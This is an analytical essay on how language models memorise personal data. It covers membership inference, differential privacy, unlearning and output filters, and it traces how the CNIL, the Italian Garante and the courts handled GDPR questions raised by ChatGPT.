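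*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore store about 29 billion bits. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to store most of the training data. But a model can use its capacity unevenly and store a few passages in full.

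Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that most membership inference attacks barely beat guessing. Some earlier attacks had succeeded because the texts from inside and outside the training data had different dates, and the attacks could pick up on that difference.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), by Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, tested a stronger attack that involves training many comparison models. Given one random text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack still identified the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic settings, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest models tested had about a billion parameters, so the result is less certain for the biggest chatbots.

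Membership inference that works poorly on average can still expose someone whose data is unusual. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises household appliances from energy consumption. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which reveals that their data was used in training. Small specialised models like this one are a more promising target for membership inference than a general chatbot.

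### Duplicates and differential privacy

Léautier lists many countermeasures and warns that most have no formal guarantee, meaning a proof that limits what an attacker can learn. This is correct, but a measure such as removing duplicates from the training data can be useful without one. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022) that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. Removing repeated passages should therefore prevent much of the regurgitation. But a program that looks for repeated passages may miss a telephone number that appears on ten differently worded pages, and models can memorise even a text that occurs once.

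Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. At each training step, the program limits how far any one example can change the parameters and adds random noise. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's data, and M is the training procedure, then for every set S of possible results

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that has a probability of 1% without a person's data can have a probability of at most about 2.7% with it. Likewise, a membership inference test that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of the people in it. With ε = 8, the multiplier (e^ε) is about 2,981, so the limit on a 1% result is above 100% and excludes nothing. A claim that a model has differential privacy therefore means little without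 the value of ε.

Léautier writes that training with enough noise can produce an anonymous model, though this sometimes reduces its performance. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) tested this on a language model with a billion parameters, using ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Google detected no memorisation in the 50-token test, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

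The guarantee also applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If someone's data appears in five sequences, the effective ε rises to 10 and the multiplier rises from about 7 to about 22,000. Even this unusually careful training therefore guarantees very little for people who appear often on the web.

### Unlearning

Deleting a record from a training dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The privacy think tank FPF (2025) links the interest in machine unlearning partly to the extraction of training data from ChatGPT. LINC had mentioned unlearning earlier in *AI System Security* (Vallet, 2022), which presented it as a way for people to exercise their right to object to the use of their data and named a method, SISA.

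SISA divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. As cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020) explains, the models vote on each prediction, and deleting a record requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. With ten equal shards, one deletion means retraining on a tenth of the data. Storing intermediate versions of each model can reduce the work further, because retraining can restart from the last version saved before the record was used.

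Retraining only the affected shards saves less work as deletion requests accumulate. If ten people request deletion at once and each person's records are in one of ten shards, chosen at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single request can also affect several shards if web pages about that person are spread across them. Splitting the data also gives each model much less to learn from, which is a serious drawback for a large language model.

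SISA's guarantee is strong because the new models have never been trained on the deleted record, but it covers only that record. The models may still produce the same fact from another document. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski, Lee and colleagues found that removing some people's information and retraining could make other people's information extractable.

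Approximate unlearning avoids this retraining by adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Researchers can prove that this has worked by using the inequality from differential privacy to compare the adjusted model with one retrained without the data, but such proofs exist mainly for simple models. Developers of large language models usually have to test whether the data's influence remains, and ActuIA, a French trade publication, reports that Feng and colleagues judged the existing tests inconclusive in 2025. BlueDot Impact's *What is machine unlearning and why is it useful* notes that removed knowledge can return when someone trains the model further, even on apparently unrelated data.

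Léautier's description of unlearning as a way to erase the influence of chosen data is therefore too generous. It fits retraining on shards, but approximate methods may only make the influence harder to detect. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) likewise see gaps, sometimes sizable, between what unlearning can do and what regulation could use it for.

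### Filters on the output

Filters are easier to adopt, because a company can add them to a model it did not train. *Foray into the security toolbox of large language models (2/2)* (Léautier, 2024) describes filters that look for patterns such as card numbers, recognise names and addresses, or use a second language model to assess the answer. Pattern matching and name recognition can miss a description that identifies someone by their personal situation rather than by name. Companies also add standing instructions to the prompt not to reveal personal data, but users can often get round them.

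A filter that compares every answer with the training data can block every exact copy longer than a set length. But Ippolito, Tramèr, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that a model with such a filter could still output the same information with small changes. Anyone who can download the model can also run it without the filter.

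Léautier mentions one output method that does have a formal guarantee, *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022) by Majmudar and colleagues. He describes it as replacing suspiciously probable tokens. It actually mixes the model's probabilities with a blind draw from the vocabulary. If the model gives a token the probability p, the vocabulary has V tokens and λ is the model's share of the mixture, the new probability is

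λp + (1 − λ)/V

The method makes text much less useful than Léautier's phrase "certain loss of usefulness" suggests. If V is 50,000 and λ is 0.9, one token in ten is random, which would already ruin most texts. In the worst case, one person's data could change p from 0 to 1, making the token about 450,000 times as probable. This corresponds to an ε of about 13 for a single token. To reach ε = 1, only about one token in 29,000 could come from the model. With a larger λ, the method may reduce leaks in practice, but its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful.

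### The CNIL's testing tools

Because so few measures come with a useful proof, developers need to test their models. Léautier wrote in October 2024 that the CNIL was working on tools to assess language models and would publish them "shortly". Eight months later, CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a software library for privacy tests, at least partly open source. The CNIL leads the project and supplies the legal framework. PEReN, a state centre for digital expertise, writes most of the software, while the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a research project led by the institute Inria contribute their knowledge of attacks. The project is broader than the tools Léautier promised because it covers AI models in general.

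CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to test the library as unpaid volunteers. Tests were scheduled for April to June 2026 and publication for the autumn, two years after Léautier's article. Applicants are asked to explain how the library could access their model and whether they could supply substitute models for comparison. Many companies may struggle to supply substitutes, since this can mean training similar models several times.

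The call also describes attribute inference, in which an attacker knows part of a person's record and tries out values for the rest. In its example, the attacker enters someone's age, sex and postcode with different incomes and sees which income makes the model most confident. The result is weaker evidence of a leak than the call implies, because the model may have learned only that people in that postcode tend to be rich. A sound test would compare the model with one trained without that person's record.

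Another CNIL tool, Genmod, traces how open-weight models derive from one another. According to CNIL's *AI* (2026), the August update made it faster and easier to use and added an English version. If a test finds personal data in one model, Genmod can help identify descendants that may contain the same data, though it does not measure memorisation itself.

The CNIL's guidance on tests recommends starting with simple attacks and moving on to harder ones. Its example is a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports. If simple prompts recover only public text, the hospital can either assume that the medical reports are equally exposed or test this with harder attacks.

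CNIL also warns that resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another, and that a quick test can prove memorisation but cannot rule it out. Even a large test can miss leaks. If a developer tries one attack on the records of 1,000 randomly chosen people and recovers none, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 people in a dataset covering a million.

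## The legal analysis and the CNIL's early position

A company needs a legal right to train a chatbot on web pages about people, and Part 2 of the dossier deals with this requirement. Erevan Malroux, a lawyer in the CNIL's economic affairs department, wrote that part, so the legal analysis came from outside LINC.

### No legal void

Malroux considers the term "legal void" a misuse of language, though many commentators in early 2023 thought ChatGPT had arrived in one. Where no specific rule covers a practice, general principles apply, and whatever they don't forbid is allowed. A judge must decide the case even without a specific rule. People usually speak of a void when they are unsure what the law means or unhappy with what it permits.

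The argument is correct but modest. It means that a company cannot treat the absence of a law on chatbots as permission. But a company that wants to copy millions of web pages needs to know whether this is legal before a judge rules, and Malroux concedes that there were no precedents.

Malroux uses copyright as an example. A 2019 EU directive allows companies to collect publicly accessible works for text and data mining, even for profit, unless the authors object. Malroux counts this mining among the techniques used to build generative AI, and concludes that European law was already fairly precise on this point. American law was less clear because it depended on the flexible doctrine of fair use. But Malroux also asks how authors are supposed to object, and whether a lone writer could do so as easily as a large organisation.

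To decide whether an output infringes copyright, a French court would ask whether the earlier work is original and whether the generated text or picture reproduces it, or borrows its original features, without permission. A lawfully trained model could therefore still produce an infringing picture.

### What the GDPR requires

The copyright exception does not authorize the use of personal data, since an author who allows copying can't waive the rights of the people mentioned in the text. Malroux applies the GDPR to the collection of web data for training and to the reuse of conversations.

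A company does not always need consent to use personal data. Malroux mentions alternatives but does not name the most relevant one, legitimate interest. This legal basis allows a company to use the data if its interest is lawful, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and people's rights and interests do not outweigh its own.

Even when it does not ask for consent, the company must tell people how it uses their data and where it got them. People can request a copy, have errors corrected, object to the use of their data and, in some cases, have the data erased. A company whose plans pose a high risk must also carry out an impact assessment beforehand. Malroux's example of high risk is an innovative use of data collected on a large scale, which fits ChatGPT well. The assessment must cover bias and poor data quality as well as leaks.

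The right of access is a right against the company, which has to search its own records. Malroux explains that asking ChatGPT what it knows about you doesn't work, because a chatbot generates likely text rather than looking things up. ChatGPT could reply that it has never heard of you even if OpenAI trained the model on a forum post you wrote, and if it produces a biography, it may have made it up.

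Near the end of the article, Malroux confusingly says that the GDPR mainly concerns those who use AI systems and the draft AI Act mainly those who supply them. A supplier such as OpenAI is also responsible under the GDPR, as the rest of the article assumes, because it decides what data to collect and why.

Malroux's article leaves open whether the safeguards around web collection were good enough to make consent unnecessary, and how people could exercise their rights over a trained model, from which others might recover their data.

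### The spring of 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. After a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, it issued an emergency order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), in a later judgment on the case, dates the order to 30 March, and the Garante announced it the next day. The regulator doubted that OpenAI had informed people properly or had a legal basis for training, and it objected to inaccurate data and the lack of an age check.

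In April, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of demands by the end of the month. ChatGPT was back in Italy by 28 April. OpenAI had published more information, added an age declaration and given users and non-users a way to object. It also offered to delete inaccurate data, saying it could not correct them. None of the measures Malroux lists settled whether the training had a legal basis.

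On 13 April, the CNIL announced that it was investigating five complaints about ChatGPT, including one by the deputy Éric Bothorel. Blocman (2023) reports in *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* that France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed blocking the service. The Spanish authority opened its own investigation the same day. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set up a working group on ChatGPT.

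The CNIL's action plan followed on 16 May. It had four aims: to understand AI systems, guide their development, support innovative companies, and audit systems and protect people. The CNIL promised recommendations on choosing training data, defining the purpose of a general model and handling people's rights. It also acknowledged that the legal framework for generative AI needed clarification.

### Whether the dossier framed the CNIL's position

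The plan appeared about three weeks after the dossier, describes all four parts of the dossier and lists problems that the dossier discusses, such as web scraping (the automated copying of web pages), the reuse of conversations and bias. This overlap does not show that the dossier shaped the plan, since any data protection lawyer would have found the same problems in ChatGPT.

The CNIL had also chosen much of its agenda earlier. On 26 January, the CNIL (2023) announced an AI department with five staff and a programme of work on training datasets, including data from open sources. It left questions about the trained models for later. Some of the dossier's wording clearly came from this announcement. Malroux repeats a phrase about the need to "ensure balanced regulation" and let organisations, individuals and the CNIL control the risks to privacy.

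The slides of Félicien Vallet, a CNIL AI specialist, are closer to Malroux's article. *IA génératives* (Vallet, 2023), a talk he gave on 5 June, lists the Garante's four doubts in the same order and includes the same aside that correcting data appears impossible. One author may have copied from the other, but both were summarising the same Italian announcements.

Vallet says more about trained models than Malroux does, and states that their legal status "pose question" (raises questions). The slides also compare chatbots with search engines, which can hide results about a person without changing the web pages. A company could likewise filter its chatbot's answers without changing the model. Vallet warns that the comparison is limited because language models have many more uses than a search index.

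Some people who wrote for LINC also worked on the CNIL's wider AI projects. Vallet wrote LINC's 2022 article on AI security and gave talks for the AI department. Léautier wrote several of LINC's later articles, including one that announced the CNIL's testing tools. This overlap makes an exchange of ideas likely, but it doesn't show that the dossier changed a decision.

The evidence of influence on later guidance is better for LINC articles outside the dossier. The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) refers readers to LINC's articles on machine unlearning and on attacks. The CNIL's guidance on whether a model is anonymous also cites the article on attacks.

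A LINC article also has a different status from the CNIL's official guidance. LINC's writers can raise a problem without resolving it, while the CNIL uses recommendations to tell companies how it interprets the GDPR. Recommendations are not law either, and a court can disagree with them.

### Legitimate interest and web scraping

The CNIL (2024) published its first recommendations on developing AI after a public consultation, and more followed in 2025. They cover development rather than deployment, as the CNIL's *AI system development* explains, so they are less useful for problems that arise when people use a finished chatbot.

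In its June 2025 recommendations, the CNIL largely answered Malroux's question about collection. According to Inside Privacy's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on Legitimate Interest as a Legal Basis*, the CNIL considers legitimate interest the most likely basis for AI developers because consent is hard to obtain. Scraping can therefore be lawful without consent, but each developer has to show that its project meets the conditions.

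The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025), published in February during a Paris summit on AI, is similarly accommodating. Developers may use very large datasets if they generally select and clean the data. If they cannot contact people individually, a general notice on a website may be enough. The developer of a general-purpose model can usually name only the categories of sources or a few main sources.

Someone who reads in such a notice that a company used "public forums" still doesn't know whether it took their posts. The right of access should let them find out, and in its 2024 text on rights the CNIL says that developers who scrape the web must keep the addresses of the pages to pass on to people who ask. It also suggests a list where people can register to keep their data on certain sites out of future collections.

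### Rights over a trained model

The CNIL dated its text on rights 2 July 2024, three weeks after opening a consultation on the subject, so the text probably has the draft wording rather than the final wording. It distinguishes the training dataset, where a developer can often find and delete a record, from the model, where each record's influence is spread over many parameters.

Suppose a woman suspects that a model has memorised her address. The developer can ask her for details that would help to find it, then try a set of carefully chosen prompts and send her any outputs that contain her data. Prompting therefore has a limited role in answering an access request, but the developer must not present a negative result as proof that the model hasn't memorised her address. If the developer can't rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling her so.

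If someone wants their address erased and the developer still has the training data, the developer can delete the record and retrain the model. The CNIL wants developers to consider retraining whenever the burden is not disproportionate, especially if the data are sensitive. Developers can group requests and retrain periodically. The deadline for handling a request is normally one month, which can be extended by two more.

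The final position of February 2025 confirms that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulties can sometimes justify a refusal. This matters most for large language models, which are the most expensive to retrain.

The text on rights also helps answer a question from Vallet's slides, whether a false answer about someone could breach the GDPR. The CNIL considers even a false output about an identifiable person to be personal data. People like Bothorel can therefore rely on the GDPR's accuracy rules, though a false answer is not necessarily a breach.

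### When a model is anonymous

People have rights over a model only if it contains personal data. In June 2024, the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts, and then asked the EDPB for guidance. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 in response that December.

According to the CNIL's summary, a model designed to provide information about people in its training data is always subject to the GDPR. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could identify those people from its parameters or extract their data with queries. The authorities have to judge this case by case.

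In July 2025, the CNIL set out a procedure for applying the opinion. Developers look for warning signs, such as duplicates in the training data, and in most cases must then attack their own model to see what they can recover. An organisation that trains a language model on unmodified web datasets has to run such tests. The chance of extraction by reasonably likely means must be "insignificant". The CNIL gives no numerical threshold, although even a low rate can affect many people in a large dataset.

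A developer's conclusion may also stop being true when someone invents a better attack. The CNIL therefore wants developers to repeat the analysis regularly. A developer that did a thorough analysis may escape blame for an unforeseeable leak, but in serious cases the CNIL could still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

A company can also build a service around a model that is not anonymous. If users can't access the model directly and attacks on the service fail, use of the service may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model does not. This is convenient for business customers, but it depends on output filters and similar barriers, which attackers have often bypassed. The CNIL requires attack tests in every such case.

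The CNIL received little outside technical advice on this subject. Its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) summarises about 27 replies to a questionnaire on how someone could identify people from a model, and none came from someone working directly in information systems security. The guidance is also incomplete. The CNIL's programme for 2026 still includes clarifying how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

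### Hamburg's view and other criticism

The Hamburg data protection authority had taken a very different position in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relations between them. On this view, people would have no right to have a model corrected or erased, though they would still have rights over the training dataset and over a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

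Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak. A compressed file doesn't contain readable names either, but it stores them if a program can recover them, and researchers have recovered exact contact details from language models. Hamburg's better argument is that extraction may take more effort than anyone would reasonably make. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT was cheap, but it recovered arbitrary text rather than a chosen person's data. This argument justifies testing each model, as the EDPB requires, but not declaring all language models anonymous.

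In Hamburg's view, the CNIL is too strict because it makes developers test models for personal data that cannot be there. The practical difference between the two positions is limited because the CNIL often allows developers to refuse to change the model. The difference is greatest for models that anyone can download. If such a model contains personal data, the CNIL holds that every company using it has duties under the GDPR, whereas Hamburg holds that storing the model does not in itself create any.

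Other critics find the CNIL too lenient. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point to its statement that developers generally cannot identify a particular person within a model. They warn that if authorities interpret this broadly, it could become a "dangerous loophole" for refusing requests. They also cite legal scholars who argue that the right to erasure can entitle a person to full retraining, because no other method offers a proven guarantee.

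The CNIL's position partly answers the first criticism. It limits its statement to current technology and expects developers to accept extra information from the person and query the model. But it relies heavily on developers' accounts of what they can do, which outsiders without the training data will struggle to check. A right to retraining on every request would make large models almost impossible to maintain. The CNIL's balancing test avoids this, but people whose data are not especially sensitive will probably lose most of the time.

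Grasshoff and colleagues also describe a problem that neither retraining nor a balancing test solves. Other companies adapt a model and pass it on, so one person's data can end up in many derived models whose developers don't know of each other, and erasing the data from the original model does not remove it from the others.

### What became of the cases

When Vallet spoke in June 2023, each national authority could act against OpenAI on its own because the GDPR's one-stop-shop did not yet apply to the company. The one-stop-shop gives the lead to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base. It began to apply to OpenAI on 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main EU base.

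The Garante nevertheless fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for failing to identify a legal basis before it began training. The regulator also ordered a six-month information campaign. It had referred the infringements it considered ongoing to the Irish data protection authority and kept those it considered finished.

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision. It held that the Garante had not yet reached a final decision when Ireland took the lead, and so should have transferred the entire case. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion requested by the French and Swedish authorities. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law in training ChatGPT.

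*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, questions whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If it can't, according to the commentary, no authority can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. The court had good reason not to make an authority's competence depend on whether an infringement has ended, which can be hard to decide. But it did not show that Ireland could take over cases about infringements that had already ended, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide that question.

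The French complaints had not led to a published decision either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found in March 2026 that no European authority other than the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The Rome judgment mentions authorities that had sent their files to Ireland but does not name the CNIL. By the court's reasoning, the CNIL would have had only ten months to decide the complaints before it had to hand them over.

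Other complaints have gone through the Irish authority. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2026) shows that one from the Netherlands was settled and withdrawn. The privacy group noyb complained in Austria about false information and lack of access to data. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that this case reached an Irish complaints unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

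Italy's 2023 ban got faster results than any of these proceedings, since OpenAI changed its service within weeks. But other companies cannot tell from a negotiated change what the law requires.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. The proposal kept the balancing test and added an unconditional right to object. Under the existing right, people must normally give reasons related to their own situation. The amendment would write much of the CNIL's position on scraping into law, but a company that had already trained its model would still need a way to act on objections.
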